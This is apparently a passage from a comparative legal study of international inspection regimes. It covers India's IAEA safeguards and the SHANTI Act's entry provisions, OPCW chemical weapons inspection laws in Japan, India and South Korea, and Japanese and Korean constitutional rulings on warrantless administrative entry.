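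Special inspections in India are also limited to items under the agreement. The IAEA may carry one out if a report suggests the need or an unforeseen event requires immediate action, and it informs the Board afterwards. Paragraph 63 does not require India's consent for the visit, whereas the model for comprehensive agreements requires the state's consent for access to additional places. Inspectors could use a special inspection to investigate fuel missing from a listed reactor, but not to visit an unlisted building because of a rumour.

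The list is hardest to apply to reprocessing plants, because safeguarded and unsafeguarded fuel can go through the same pipes. If India has not submitted the plant, India and the IAEA can use an option in INFCIRC/66 that limits inspectors to the fuel store at first. If the two kinds of fuel cannot be measured or processed separately, the whole run comes under safeguards, and the two sides later agree which part of the output remains under them. Inspectors may therefore see all of one run and have no right to enter the plant a month later.

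If a question arises about implementation, the IAEA must give India a chance to clarify it before drawing any conclusion. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on India to remedy it. If India does not, the Board can take the further measures in the IAEA's Statute.

### An additional protocol without complementary access

India ratified its Additional Protocol in June 2014. It has the same title as Japan's and South Korea's protocols but very different content. The Hans India's *Of IAEA, additional protocol and nuclear weapons states* (2014) groups it with the protocols of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, all of which "vary significantly" from the model protocol.

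India's protocol keeps essentially only the export part of the broad declarations in Articles 2 and 3 of the model protocol. It leaves out Articles 4 to 10, which deal with complementary access and managed access. It does include counterparts to the later administrative articles on designating inspectors, issuing visas, communications and confidentiality.

Without complementary access, the missing declarations would also be much less useful, because the IAEA could not check them on site. In Japan the IAEA can compare a company's declared centrifuge work with what it finds on the premises, whereas in India the company declares nothing under the protocol unless it exports, and the IAEA has no right to visit and check. Even at a listed site, the protocol gives inspectors no right to ask to see the workshop next to the reactor at two hours' notice. A managed access clause would have no use, since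 the protocol grants no additional access to manage.

India's Additional Protocol makes inspectors' travel easier and gives the IAEA a better view of what India sells abroad, but it doesn't let inspectors into any new places. News coverage made it sound broader. World Nuclear News' *Additional Protocol for India*, which reported the Board's approval by consensus, expected the protocol to "give more power to international inspectors". The outlet's *India's Additional Protocol comes into force* (2014) described more sharing of information about power plants and work with nuclear fuel.

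### Objections from both sides

Indian critics thought the 2009 agreement conceded too much. The *India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Fact Sheet* (2008), from the website of the Indian strategist Brahma Chellaney, argued that the agreement "largely resembles" the IAEA's agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states and had few features specific to India beyond the preamble. The objection is strongest on permanence, because the recognised weapon states offer facilities voluntarily and can withdraw them, whereas India gave up that option for every facility it lists. It is weaker on scope, because a non-nuclear-weapon state under a comprehensive agreement could not have excluded eight power reactors and a weapons complex from inspection.

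Critics abroad made the opposite complaint. India had limited uranium, they argued, and its reactors and weapons programme competed for it. Foreign fuel for the listed reactors would free Indian uranium for the unlisted ones, some of which could make plutonium for weapons. Even thorough inspection of the imported uranium might then have no effect on the size of the arsenal. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *India Makes Small Non-proliferation Progress* (2014) called ratification of the protocol small progress, and noted that it came six years after India made the commitment.

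India's reply rests on the agreement's purpose, which paragraph 3 gives as guarding against the withdrawal of safeguarded material from civilian use. India never promised to limit its weapons, and the preamble describes its acceptance of inspection as a voluntary, sovereign decision in return for reliable fuel. The Hindu's *India more open to n-inspections* (2014) linked India's ratification of the protocol to the new government's push for energy security and to imports of nuclear technology.

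The reply addresses the charge of bad faith but not the argument about uranium, which does not depend on India breaking any promise. How much the imports helped the weapons programme depends on how short of uranium India would have been without them, and the IAEA cannot measure that shortage from inside listed facilities. Inspectors can establish that the listed reactors and the imported material stayed in peaceful use, which is useful to a supplier such as Australia that wants to know where its uranium went.

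### Access under the 1962 Act

In India, a treaty does not by itself impose duties on private people. This hardly mattered for most of the history of Indian safeguards, because the state ran the plants. According to PRS Legislative Research, an independent Indian institute that analyses bills, the Atomic Energy Act, 1962 allowed the government to license only its own entities and government companies. Power reactors belonged to the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, a state company under the Department of Atomic Energy.

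When inspectors arrived at Tarapur or Rajasthan, the department that answered to the IAEA also controlled the operator, so it could order the operator to admit them. A manager who refused would have been disobeying an employer, and the government would not have needed a court or a prosecutor to get inspectors in.

Section 8 of the 1962 Act allowed a person authorised by the central government to enter and inspect premises where atomic energy work took place. Parliament wrote it with Indian officials in mind, nine years before the first of the safeguards agreements still in force. It could perhaps have covered an IAEA inspector authorised by the government, but the operators were state bodies, so there was little occasion to test this.

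### The SHANTI Act

In December 2025 Parliament passed the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act, which ends the state's monopoly on running reactors and replaces both the 1962 Act and the 2010 nuclear liability law. The Bill went to the lower house on 15 December, and the official Gazette published the Act on 21 December. Parliament seems to have changed little, because the page and line references in The Gazette of India's *Corrigenda* (2026) match the Bill's layout. The corrections to this Act concern only spelling and the lettering of clauses.

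In an explanatory note from the Press Information Bureau, the government promises to uphold the highest standards of "safety, security, safeguards, and liability". The Bill gives "safeguards" a domestic meaning, though a reader familiar with the IAEA's documents would take the word to mean international inspection. Section 2(41) defines safeguards as measures under the Act, and section 3(4) leaves the central government to specify them. An Indian company that has complied with "safeguards" has therefore complied with whatever the central government has specified, which may or may not include what the IAEA wants.

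Two provisions of the Act deal with access. Section 10(3)(d) requires a licensee to admit representatives of the central government and of the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board, the safety regulator, which the Act gives a statutory basis for the first time. Section 28 allows "any person authorised" to enter and inspect. Unlike Japan's Article 68 and South Korea's Article 98(4), neither provision gives IAEA inspectors their own right of access.

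Other sections let the government exempt strategic activities from the regulator (section 25), restrict information (section 39) and close areas (section 40). These powers mostly concern places that India would never list, so they do not reduce the IAEA's existing access. They could cause problems in unusual cases. If a strategic reprocessing plant took in safeguarded fuel for a few weeks, the IAEA would have a treaty right to follow the fuel into a building that the regulator does not supervise and that outsiders may not enter. An operator handing over records there might also want written proof that section 39 permitted it. The government can solve each of these problems with an order, but could overlook the need to issue one.

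### Whether section 28 can admit an IAEA inspector

The words "any person authorised" can include a foreigner, because they do not require the person to be an Indian official. India already approves IAEA inspectors by name when it accepts their designation, so it could authorise each of them at the same time. On this reading, the inspector would have a right of entry under Indian law from the first visit, and an operator who turned the inspector away would be obstructing an authorised person.

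The argument against is that powers of entry normally serve the purposes of the Act that creates them. Section 28 is meant to let the authorities check compliance with Indian nuclear law, whereas an IAEA inspector checks whether India is complying with a treaty. A company's lawyers could therefore argue that the government had used the section for something Parliament did not intend.

The government can largely meet that objection through section 3(4). If it specified the IAEA's measures under INFCIRC/754 as safeguards for the purposes of the Act, an authorised IAEA inspector checking them would be checking compliance with the Act, which is the purpose of section 28. A court might want to see that the specification covers the agreement, that the named inspector is authorised, and that the visit stayed within the limits of the specification and the authorisation.

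Government authorisation would be weaker than a statutory right of entry, because the government can withdraw it or limit it to certain rooms and hours without going to Parliament. The IAEA could then complain that India had broken its agreement, but an inspector turned away by the operator could not point to a right of entry in Indian law. The agreement does protect inspectors' independence by giving them privileges and immunities and keeping them answerable to the IAEA, even if entering on the Indian government's authority might make them seem to work for it.

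A clumsier but more certain method is to send a government official with the IAEA inspector. Section 10(3)(d) plainly covers a government representative, who could enter a licensed plant and require what the law allows while the inspector took measurements. The operator might still object to the inspector, but a licensee that needs the government's goodwill would gain little by doing so.

A rule that named the IAEA would make most of this unnecessary. The Department of Atomic Energy published draft rules and regulations in August 2026 and asked for comments by 4 September (ThePrint, *What do the SHANTI Act rules say?*, 2026). Public attention has focused on money and licensing. The Pioneer's *DAE mandates insurance cover for nuclear operators* (2026) covers insurance, foreign reactor designs and the form of the licence, but not international inspection. *India's Nuclear Rulebook Begins to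 Take Shape* (2026), a note by the Indian law firm Fox Mandal, describes the rules as covering licences and insurance, and the regulations as covering safety authorisation and technical approval.

### Whether the new Act is in force

Section 28 has no effect until the government brings it into force, and published accounts differ on whether it has. *SHANTI Act*, a note by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, gives 21 December 2025 as the Act's effective date. According to Chambers' *Nuclear Energy Act Transforming India's Nuclear Energy Landscape*, the Act takes effect on a date that the government appoints by notification, and different provisions can start on different dates. Nuclear Engineering International's *India passes SHANTI nuclear bill* also indicated that a separate enforcement date was expected.

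The second account is more convincing. The Gazette published the Act on 21 December, but when an Act lets the government set its starting date, publication alone does not bring it into force. Norton Rose Fulbright would be right only if the government had also chosen that day as the starting date.

Later events do not settle whether the Act is in force. On 23 July 2026 the government told Parliament that it had granted no private licences and would consider applications only once it had notified the rules, according to Webindia123's *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted* (2026). That statement is consistent both with an Act that has not commenced and with one that is in force but unusable without rules. Publishing draft rules does not show that the Act is in force either, because Indian law allows a government to prepare rules under an Act before it commences.

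So an official who had to justify an entry today would be wise to check whether a notification has brought section 28 and the repeal of the 1962 Act into force, and to rely on section 8 of the 1962 Act if none has. At existing plants the choice makes little practical difference, because both laws let authorised persons in and the state still owns the operator.

### When private companies run safeguarded reactors

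The difference will appear with the first private operator. According to PRS Legislative Research, licence applications are now open to Indian companies, joint ventures between government bodies and private firms, and anyone else the government expressly permits. Companies incorporated abroad cannot apply, so Indian law should reach every operator of a safeguarded plant. Licences can cover reactors and the fabrication, transport, trade and storage of nuclear fuel. Uranium mining stays with the state, according to JSA, an Indian law firm.

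The IAEA's rights under the agreement do not depend on who owns the plant, but private ownership changes how India must uphold them. India has to get records in English from a private company's accountants, keep them for at least two years, obtain design information that may belong to a foreign vendor, and make sure that privately employed security guards admit inspectors who may arrive without notice. An instruction from the Department of Atomic Energy used to be enough for all of this, but each item now needs a rule, a licence condition or a contract.

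The licence is probably the best place to require operators to admit IAEA inspectors. Under the draft rules, as The Pioneer describes them, a single composite licence covers building, owning, operating and decommissioning a plant, and it cannot be split. A condition in that licence would therefore bind the operator from construction to dismantling. That matches paragraph 32 of the agreement, under which safeguards continue until the plant is no longer usable. A condition agreed at the start would also be fairer to investors than an order issued when inspectors are already on their way.

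Without such a condition, the government's leverage is uncertain. *No Compromise on Nuclear Safety* (2026), an article in the government magazine New India Samachar, stresses that the regulator can inspect any plant and shut it down at once if it falls below safety standards. But keeping out an IAEA inspector is not obviously a safety failure, so a regulator that closed a reactor over it could expect to be challenged. Closing a power station would also be a heavy penalty for a dispute over access to one room.

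Paragraph 102 of the agreement requires India to give IAEA inspectors the same protection against third-party liability as its own nationals have in a nuclear accident. The draft rules require operators to hold insurance or other financial security, so a private operator's cover has to include the inspectors. The IAEA reimburses an operator's special expenses, such as the cost of lending inspectors a crane, only if it requested them in writing and India gave notice beforehand that it would claim them.

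The duty in section 10(3)(d) falls on licensees, so it may not cover some private laboratories and workshops. JSA describes an exemption in the new Act for research and innovation, which required a licence under the 1962 Act. If a laboratory without a licence borrowed a sample of safeguarded uranium under this exemption, the agreement would let the IAEA follow the sample there unless the quantity was exempt, but there would be no licence that could include a duty to admit inspectors. Any such duty would then have to come from section 28.

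Private ownership will not by itself put a reactor on the list. Any plant that burns imported fuel will come under safeguards, and reactors of foreign design normally will too, because their suppliers insist on it. The government wants to raise nuclear capacity from about 8.8 gigawatts to 100 by 2047, which will be hard without imports. But a company could also build an Indian-designed reactor and run it on Indian uranium. Nothing in the agreement would then require safeguards, and inspectors could enter only if the government chose to classify the plant as civilian and add it to the list. India has promised to do this for civilian reactors. The government would also find it awkward to tell a commercial power company's shareholders that their plant was not civilian, and this may be a stronger pressure for listing than any clause in the agreement.

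## Chemical weapons inspections at private plants in the three states

Japan, South Korea and India belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention on the same terms, although they accept nuclear inspectors on different ones. The Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Its inspectors spend much of their time in ordinary private factories, because many of the chemicals used in weapons are also used to make ink, plastics and pesticides.

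### Routine inspections

The Convention lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with little or no peaceful use, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ink ingredient that can also be turned into mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene. A company that makes more than a set amount of these chemicals reports this to its government, which declares the plant to the OPCW. Governments also declare plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, since some of their equipment could also make weapons agents.

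An outline from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry gives the timing of inspections at these plants:

| Type of plant | Minimum notice before inspectors arrive | Maximum length of inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 chemicals | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The state must acknowledge the notice within an hour. When the inspectors reach the plant, the company has up to three hours to brief them. The inspectors write a preliminary report within 24 hours of finishing. Even the shortest notice leaves time to find an escort, while the IAEA's two-hour requests do not always do so.

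According to the ministry's 2024 outline, inspectors check that the plant has no Schedule 1 chemicals and that its activities match its declaration. At Schedule 2 plants they also check that nobody has diverted the chemicals to weapons. Under the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, they may interview staff in the presence of the state's representatives and examine records, though at Schedule 3 and other organic plants they need the state's agreement to see the records. Representatives of the state or the plant normally take any photographs or samples the inspectors want.

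No plant receives more than two routine inspections of its type a year. For Schedule 3 and other organic plants together, the yearly limit for a country is three inspections plus 5% of the number of such plants, up to a ceiling of 20. A country with 100 of these plants can therefore receive eight inspections a year, and one with 340 or more can receive 20.

A state has 30 days to reject a proposed inspector, and if it doesn't respond, the inspector is considered accepted. It can also object later, but not to a member of a team whose visit the OPCW has already announced. A government therefore cannot delay an announced inspection by objecting to the inspectors.

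### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only declared plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any facility or location in that country, declared or not. Gade (2013), a former OPCW chief inspector writing in an Indian journal, calls this the most significant aspect of the Convention.

The inspected state cannot veto a challenge inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, can stop one within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if three-quarters of its members (31) consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The IAEA's special inspections under a comprehensive safeguards agreement are much weaker, because access to additional places requires the state's agreement.

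The inspected state can still take several days to let inspectors in:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The OPCW tells the state which place it will inspect | At least 12 hours before the team lands |
| The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after the team lands |
| The team reaches the edge of the site | 36 hours after it lands |
| The team gets access inside the perimeter that the requesting state specified | 108 hours after it lands |
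| The inspection ends | 84 hours after it begins, unless the state agrees to more |

Much of the delay is time for settling where the perimeter runs, which can take 72 hours. Inspectors monitor the exits during that time, so removing a large piece of equipment would be risky, though removing a few files would be easier.

Inside the perimeter, the state and the inspectors negotiate access room by room, a procedure called managed access. Under the Convention, the state may, for example, remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit chemical analysis to whether particular chemicals are present, or have the inspectors pick a number of buildings at random to inspect. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way. Managed access is also available in routine inspections of plants that make other organic chemicals.

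The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to allow "the greatest degree of access" while taking account of its constitutional duties on property rights and on searches and seizures. The state may not use those duties to hide a violation. This is more demanding than the "unable" clause in the IAEA's Additional Protocol, because a state that had merely failed to pass a law on entry could not cite its constitution.

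The annex on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site limits challenge inspections to specially designated inspectors and bars nationals of the requesting and inspected states from the team. But the requesting state may send an observer if the inspected state agrees, so an official of a rival government could enter a private factory.

### The implementing laws

Japan promulgated its chemical weapons law on 5 April 1995, 16 days after the Aum Shinrikyo sect released sarin on the Tokyo subway. Japanese Law Translation's English text of the *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (1995) includes amendments up to 2022.

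India's Parliament passed its law in August 2000, but the law did not take effect until 1 July 2005, eight years after the Convention did. The Gazette of India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000) contains the original text. Section 3 gives the Convention provisions in the Act's Schedule "the force of law in India", even if other laws conflict with them. The government can update the Schedule by notification when members amend the Convention. India's nuclear legislation does not give the country's safeguards agreement similar force.

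| | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspections | Wherever people handle toxic chemicals or their raw materials, and other places the OPCW designates (Article 30) | Anyone who makes, uses or trades in scheduled chemicals, or makes other organic chemicals (section 19) |
| Challenge inspections | No separate provision; the words "other places" cover them | Any facility or location (section 19(2)) |
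| Escort | An industry ministry official must be present | An enforcement officer must accompany inspectors |
| Occupier's duties | Show and allow photographs of documents and articles, answer questions, give samples free of charge | Produce relevant records, allow interviews, photographs and samples, comply with requests that help the inspection |
| Penalty for refusal | Fine of up to ¥300,000 | One year to life in prison, and a fine of up to 100,000 rupees |
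| Business secrets | No specific provision in the chapter on OPCW inspections | One year to life in prison for disclosing confidential information (section 44) |

South Korea's first implementing law, which appears in the OPCW's *Legislation compendium*, controlled the manufacture and trade of specific chemicals. A 2006 act added biological weapons. The 1540 Committee (2010), a UN Security Council body that tracks national laws against proliferation, cites the act's penalties for making such weapons. It also cites Article 6 of the Constitution, which makes ratified treaties part of South Korean law.

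Article 6 gives OPCW inspectors in South Korea a stronger legal basis than a treaty alone would give them in India. The Convention's rules on access, escorts and managed access already have domestic force, so the government could rely on them if the 2006 act left something out. But the Convention places these duties on the state and sets no punishment for a factory manager who refuses to let inspectors in. A prosecutor would need an offence in a South Korean statute. The Nuclear Safety Act's penalties for refusing foreign inspectors would not apply, because they cover only nuclear inspections.

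### Entry and escorts

Japan's chemical weapons law works much like Article 68 of its nuclear law. It gives foreign inspectors a right of entry, requires a Japanese official to be present, and refers to the treaty to set the limits. A warehouse owner who has never handled chemicals can't refuse entry on that ground if the OPCW designates the warehouse and the Convention allows the visit. Unlike IAEA inspectors on complementary access under the nuclear law, OPCW inspectors may also question people anywhere the right of entry applies, and anyone who stays silent or lies can be fined.

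The Japanese official has a duty to help the inspection run "appropriately and smoothly" within the scope of the Convention. A company can therefore complain to this official if an inspector asks for too much, but the official must also help the inspection proceed. The industry ministry may also have the National Institute of Technology and Evaluation, a technical agency, observe. In cases that the Cabinet specifies, a foreign ministry official must also attend. Where necessary, officials visit the plant before the inspection to prepare, according to the ministry's 2024 outline.

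Article 30(2) lets a representative of another member state observe an inspection. The Convention provides for such observers only in challenge inspections, so Japan evidently wrote the provision for those inspections, though the Act never uses the term. Another government can also obtain information without sending an observer. If it makes a request under the Convention, Article 32(2) allows the minister to require a report from people who handle toxic chemicals and from "other persons".

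India's chemical weapons Act distinguishes more sharply between routine and challenge inspections, and would exempt the warehouse owner only from routine ones. It expressly gives OPCW inspectors their own rights, whereas the SHANTI Act refers only to "any person authorised". Foreign inspectors therefore have a clearer legal right to inspect a pesticide factory in India than a nuclear reactor.

Section 19 gives inspectors the right to "inspect" but does not mention entry. A court would probably treat entry as part of inspection, because inspecting a factory normally requires going inside. If the wording ever caused trouble, the Indian enforcement officer could go in first and bring the inspectors along. The officer has an express right to enter any building or place, with whatever help the officer considers necessary, to perform the functions of the National Authority, the government body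 that implements the Convention. Those functions include managing inspections.

### Penalties for refusing inspectors

In Japan, the maximum fine for refusing a chemical weapons inspection is 300,000 yen, less than a third of the 1 million yen for refusing the IAEA. The same maximum applies to a company and its manager. Refusing an observer, refusing the installation of a seal, or damaging a seal without justification carries the same fine. Seals apply only at plants licensed to make "specific chemicals", the Act's most tightly controlled category.

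Those licensed plants face heavier consequences. A fine under the Act disqualifies a company from holding a licence for three years and is a ground for revoking the one it has. Continuing to manufacture after an order to stop can lead to three years in prison. But most factories that make ordinary industrial chemicals only have to notify the ministry of their quantities, so they have no licence to lose. A large chemical company with a valuable secret process might prefer paying 300,000 yen to letting inspectors see it.

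In India, a manager who delays an OPCW inspector faces one year to life in prison under section 45, the same range as for making or using a chemical weapon under section 40. The same penalty applies to anyone who obstructs an observer or an Indian enforcement officer. A company can be fined only 100,000 rupees, but the people in charge of its business are also liable unless they did not know of the offence or took all due care to prevent it.

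Such a severe penalty may be hard to use. Judges could be reluctant to jail a manager for a year over a short delay, and section 49 requires the government's approval for any prosecution. Sections 21 and 45 also overlap. Section 21 makes it an offence to refuse inspectors' requests wilfully and "without reasonable excuse", but section 45 doesn't mention an excuse. A manager who kept inspectors out of a room during a dangerous reaction would therefore want the court to apply section 21.

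A more practical threat is the National Authority's power under section 10 to order a company to close or to have its electricity or water supply cut off. Authorised Indian officers can also break open a door to search for goods or evidence connected with an offence under the Act. Because obstructing an inspection is such an offence, this power might get officers into a factory that had locked inspectors out, but it would not clearly allow the international inspectors to continue their own work.

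### Business secrets

An Indian official who leaks a company's secrets faces the same range of punishment as a manager who refuses inspectors. Section 44 covers what the National Authority learns from declarations and what an enforcement officer learns during an inspection. It does not obviously cover information that only the OPCW inspector saw, so the company has to rely on the OPCW's own confidentiality rules to protect it.

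India's National Authority for the CWC also gives escort officers the job of protecting the plant's confidential information during industry inspections. In a challenge inspection, section 7 makes the National Authority responsible for negotiating managed access. A company still has no right to decide what inspectors may see, but it knows which officials to approach. The nearest equivalent in Japan is the escort's duty to keep the inspection within the scope of the Convention. Beyond that, a company would depend on the Convention itself and on general civil service law.

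### India's two restrictions on inspections

Section 4 is one of two clauses in the Indian Act that narrow the inspection rights in the Convention. It lets the government refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility if it considers the inspection contrary to India's national security or economic interests. The Convention contains no such exception, so India would breach it by using the clause, even though the refusal would be lawful under Indian law.

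Section 4 does not mention ordinary factories. To invoke it against a challenge inspection of a private plant, the government would apparently have to call the plant a chemical weapons production facility, which is what it would want to deny. The clause would be more useful at a former weapons plant that India had already declared.

Section 19(7) will matter more often, because it forbids inspectors to send samples to a laboratory outside India. The Convention lets the OPCW send samples to laboratories it has designated, and requires at least two of them to analyse each sample that leaves the site. India has had a designated laboratory, at a defence research establishment in Gwalior. But a state that had accused India of making chemical weapons would be unlikely to trust an Indian defence laboratory to clear India. Inspectors can still analyse samples at the plant, which is enough for most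 routine questions.

The United States adopted very similar restrictions in 1998, two years before India's Act. American law lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility if the inspection may threaten national security, and it bars samples from leaving the country for analysis. India can refuse inspections at fewer places than the United States can, but it can cite economic interests as well as national security.

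### Inspections in practice

India and South Korea both had chemical weapons to destroy. India declared 1,044 tonnes of sulphur mustard in June 1997. Five years earlier, it had renounced chemical weapons in a joint declaration with Pakistan without indicating that it had any. It finished destroying its stockpile in March 2009, a month before its extended deadline. South Korea finished in July 2008. It asked for confidentiality, so the OPCW refers to it as "a State Party" in documents and does not publish the size of its stockpile.

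OPCW inspectors verified the destruction in both countries. The Convention lets them stay at a destruction plant for as long as the work lasts, which is far more intrusive than a 24-hour visit to a factory. Because the weapons belonged to the state, these inspections did not test either government's power over private occupiers. They do show that both governments could admit foreign inspectors to some of their most sensitive military sites for long periods.

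Factory inspections are much less frequent than nuclear ones. In 2019 the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections worldwide, while the IAEA carried out 95 inspections in South Korea alone in 2020. With nearly 5,000 industrial sites open to inspection, the average site could expect an inspection about once in 20 years, though plants with the most dangerous chemicals receive more visits. Many managers will therefore have to look up their duties when they receive notice of an inspection.

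As of 2025, no member had requested a challenge inspection. A request is a public accusation, and it may force the accuser to reveal intelligence. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the evidence is gone, the accused state can claim to have been cleared. The accuser may also have to pay part of the inspection's cost if the Council decides that the request abused the procedure.

Members can take the milder step of asking another state for clarification, and that state must answer within 10 days. In October 2021, 45 members used this procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The right to request a challenge inspection may still deter cheating, but no real challenge inspection has tested Japan's "other places" or India's section 19(2) against an unwilling occupier.

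### Whether India objects to inspectors or to unequal treaties

India joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for all members, but has refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. This suggests that India objects more to unequal treaties than to foreign inspectors. Under the Convention, the United States and Russia also had to declare and destroy their stockpiles, and their factories are open to the same inspections as India's. Indians such as Gade have also led inspections in other countries.

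The strongest evidence for the inference is how much India accepted. The introduction to the Act, as Indian Kanoon reproduces it, describes challenge inspections "at short notice on any facility or location", so Parliament knew what it was agreeing to. India has never given the IAEA anything comparable. Even the Act's two restrictions fit the inference reasonably well, because India may have wanted the same exceptions as the United States. They also fit the simpler explanation that India, like the United States, dislikes inspectors and limits them where it can.

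The two treaties differed in more than equality. India valued chemical weapons much less than nuclear ones and was willing to give them up. Staying out of the Convention would also have hurt its large chemical industry, because from April 2000 members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. For these reasons, India might have accepted a somewhat unequal chemical treaty. After all, it accepted nuclear inspections at listed reactors in return for foreign fuel, under an agreement very different from those of the recognised weapon states.

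The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is harder to reconcile with the inference. It bans nuclear tests and provides for on-site inspections on the same terms for all members, but India refused to sign it. India argued that the treaty was unequal in effect because countries that had already tested many weapons could keep and improve them, and it wanted a commitment to disarmament. Indian negotiators were also wary of inspections based on another state's intelligence. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention, which India had signed three years earlier, lets a state use such intelligence to request a challenge inspection.

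India's objection to such inspections therefore seems to depend on what inspectors might find. It accepted them for chemical weapons, which it was giving up anyway, but resisted them where it wanted to keep a nuclear option. Its Additional Protocol fits this pattern because it leaves out complementary access. Equal terms probably make inspections easier for an Indian government to defend in Parliament, but they have not been enough to make India accept inspections that might come near its nuclear weapons programme.

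## Whether inspectors may enter private premises without a warrant

Japan and South Korea probably allow international inspectors to enter business premises without a judge's warrant, provided a statute authorises the visit and enforces it with penalties instead of force. India's Constitution does not require a warrant, but the Supreme Court requires a law that justifies and limits the intrusion. The courts developed these rules in cases about tax officials, police and customs officers. No court in the three countries appears to have ruled on an inspection by the IAEA, the OPCW or any other international body, so any conclusion about international inspectors is an inference from these cases.

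### Japan: the Kawasaki ruling

Article 35 of Japan's Constitution protects "homes, papers and effects" against entry, search and seizure without a warrant, which must describe the place and the things to be seized. Because the article makes an exception for lawful arrests, the Supreme Court of Japan has held that a statute may also let officers search the scene without a warrant when they catch an offender in the act. The exception does not cover an inspector who suspects nobody of a crime.

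The leading case on administrative inspections began at the tax office in Kawasaki, which suspected that a taxpayer had under-reported income for 1962. An official asked to see the sales and purchase ledgers, the taxpayer refused, and prosecutors brought charges. The taxpayer argued that a compulsory inspection without a warrant violated Article 35. On 22 November 1972 all 15 judges of the Supreme Court of Japan upheld the conviction, but they rejected the lower court's view that Article 35 applies only to criminal procedure. They weighed four factors:

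- The inspection served only to collect tax fairly and accurately, not to establish criminal liability.
- It might uncover tax evasion, but it did not generally work as a direct means of gathering criminal evidence. The law limited officials to the business records of people with a defined connection to the tax, and did not select those people by suspicion of a crime.
- The penalty for refusal put only indirect, psychological pressure on the taxpayer. The court thought the penalty not necessarily light, but not so severe as to amount to physical force.
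- Tax collection could not work without effective inspections, and this degree of pressure was not out of proportion to that need.

The Kawasaki case was about ledgers, but in July 1992 the court applied similar reasoning to entry. The later case concerned buildings near Narita airport that the government had banned people from using. Officials could enter them without a warrant to check that the owners were obeying the ban. The court noted that the officials had to carry identification and could not use physical force, and that the statute said the power was not for criminal investigation.

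Most of these factors favor the IAEA's right of entry under Article 68 of the Reactor Regulation Act. Inspectors verify a treaty commitment, the sanction is a fine, and Japan could not comply with its safeguards agreement if occupiers were free to refuse entry. Paragraph 7 most closely resembles the tax law because it covers only holders of controlled material, much as the tax law covered only people with a connection to the tax.

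Complementary access under paragraph 8 is harder to defend. The IAEA may ask to visit a warehouse because something about it looks wrong, and using controlled material there without permission could be an offence. The occupier could argue that the IAEA chose the place out of suspicion. The government would answer that the IAEA is checking whether Japan's declaration is complete, not whether the occupier is guilty. That answer seems good enough for a warehouse. Entry to a private home, which paragraph 8 does not exclude, would be much harder to defend, because Article 35 mentions homes first and neither ruling concerned an ordinary home.

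Article 68(6), the bar on criminal investigation, does not cover IAEA inspectors. A court following the Narita ruling might also take this into account, although it could infer the same limit from the purpose of the safeguards agreement.

Short notice is a smaller problem in Japan. In a 1973 tax case, the Supreme Court of Japan held that the law did not always require officials to announce the date and place of an inspection beforehand or explain their specific reasons. It also found the penalties for refusing an inspection neither markedly unreasonable nor disproportionate.

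If the Diet gave inspectors the power to enter by force, the Kawasaki ruling would no longer cover them. Tax officers apply to a judge when they want to search by force in a criminal investigation. In one case reported by the Courts of Japan, a Tokyo Summary Court judge issued seven permits in December 1967 to search a company's head office and its Ueno branch, even though the company was not a named suspect. An international inspectorate with powers of forced entry would probably need a similar procedure.

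### South Korea: Articles 12 and 16

Article 12 of South Korea's Constitution requires a warrant issued by a judge at a prosecutor's request for arrest, detention, search and seizure. Article 16 requires a warrant for a search or seizure in a residence.

According to the Ministry of Government Legislation's *법령 입안 심사 기준* (2026), a manual for drafting laws, the general view is that Article 16 of the Constitution applies to criminal procedure. Drafters therefore need not require a warrant for administrative entry. Government drafters must follow the manual in principle, though its preface allows some flexibility in special circumstances. The manual is good evidence of how the government reads the Constitution, but it does not bind the courts.

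South Korea's Constitutional Court has not decided whether an ordinary site inspection requires a warrant, though it has ruled on related questions several times. In October 2002 it upheld a law that let officials seize unrated video games without a warrant. The court reasoned that the warrant requirement does not in principle apply to immediate administrative enforcement, which is by nature urgent, because waiting for a judge would defeat its purpose. An IAEA request with two hours' notice is also urgent, but the NSSC would need a different argument for a routine visit announced a week ahead, because that is not urgent.

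In September 2004, South Korea's Constitutional Court considered a law that punished suspects for refusing to give fingerprints. It held that no warrant was necessary because the penalty exerted only psychological pressure and suspects could still decide whether to cooperate. The Nuclear Safety Act works in the same way, since an occupier who refuses entry faces prosecution but nobody may enter by force.

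That argument has limits. In January 2008 the court struck down a provision that fined witnesses for ignoring a special prosecutor's order to accompany investigators, and several justices thought the fine bypassed the warrant requirement. The abstract of *KFTC's Investigation Practices and the Principles of Criminal Procedure*, a study of the Korea Fair Trade Commission, similarly questions whether a government may use fines, let alone criminal penalties, to obtain consent to inspections of company offices that are voluntary in form.

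The commission inspects offices even without a warrant. According to Shin, Cho and Park in *Competition Inspections in 25 Jurisdictions*, it can start an on-site investigation at any time without prior notice, so South Korean companies are used to surprise visits.

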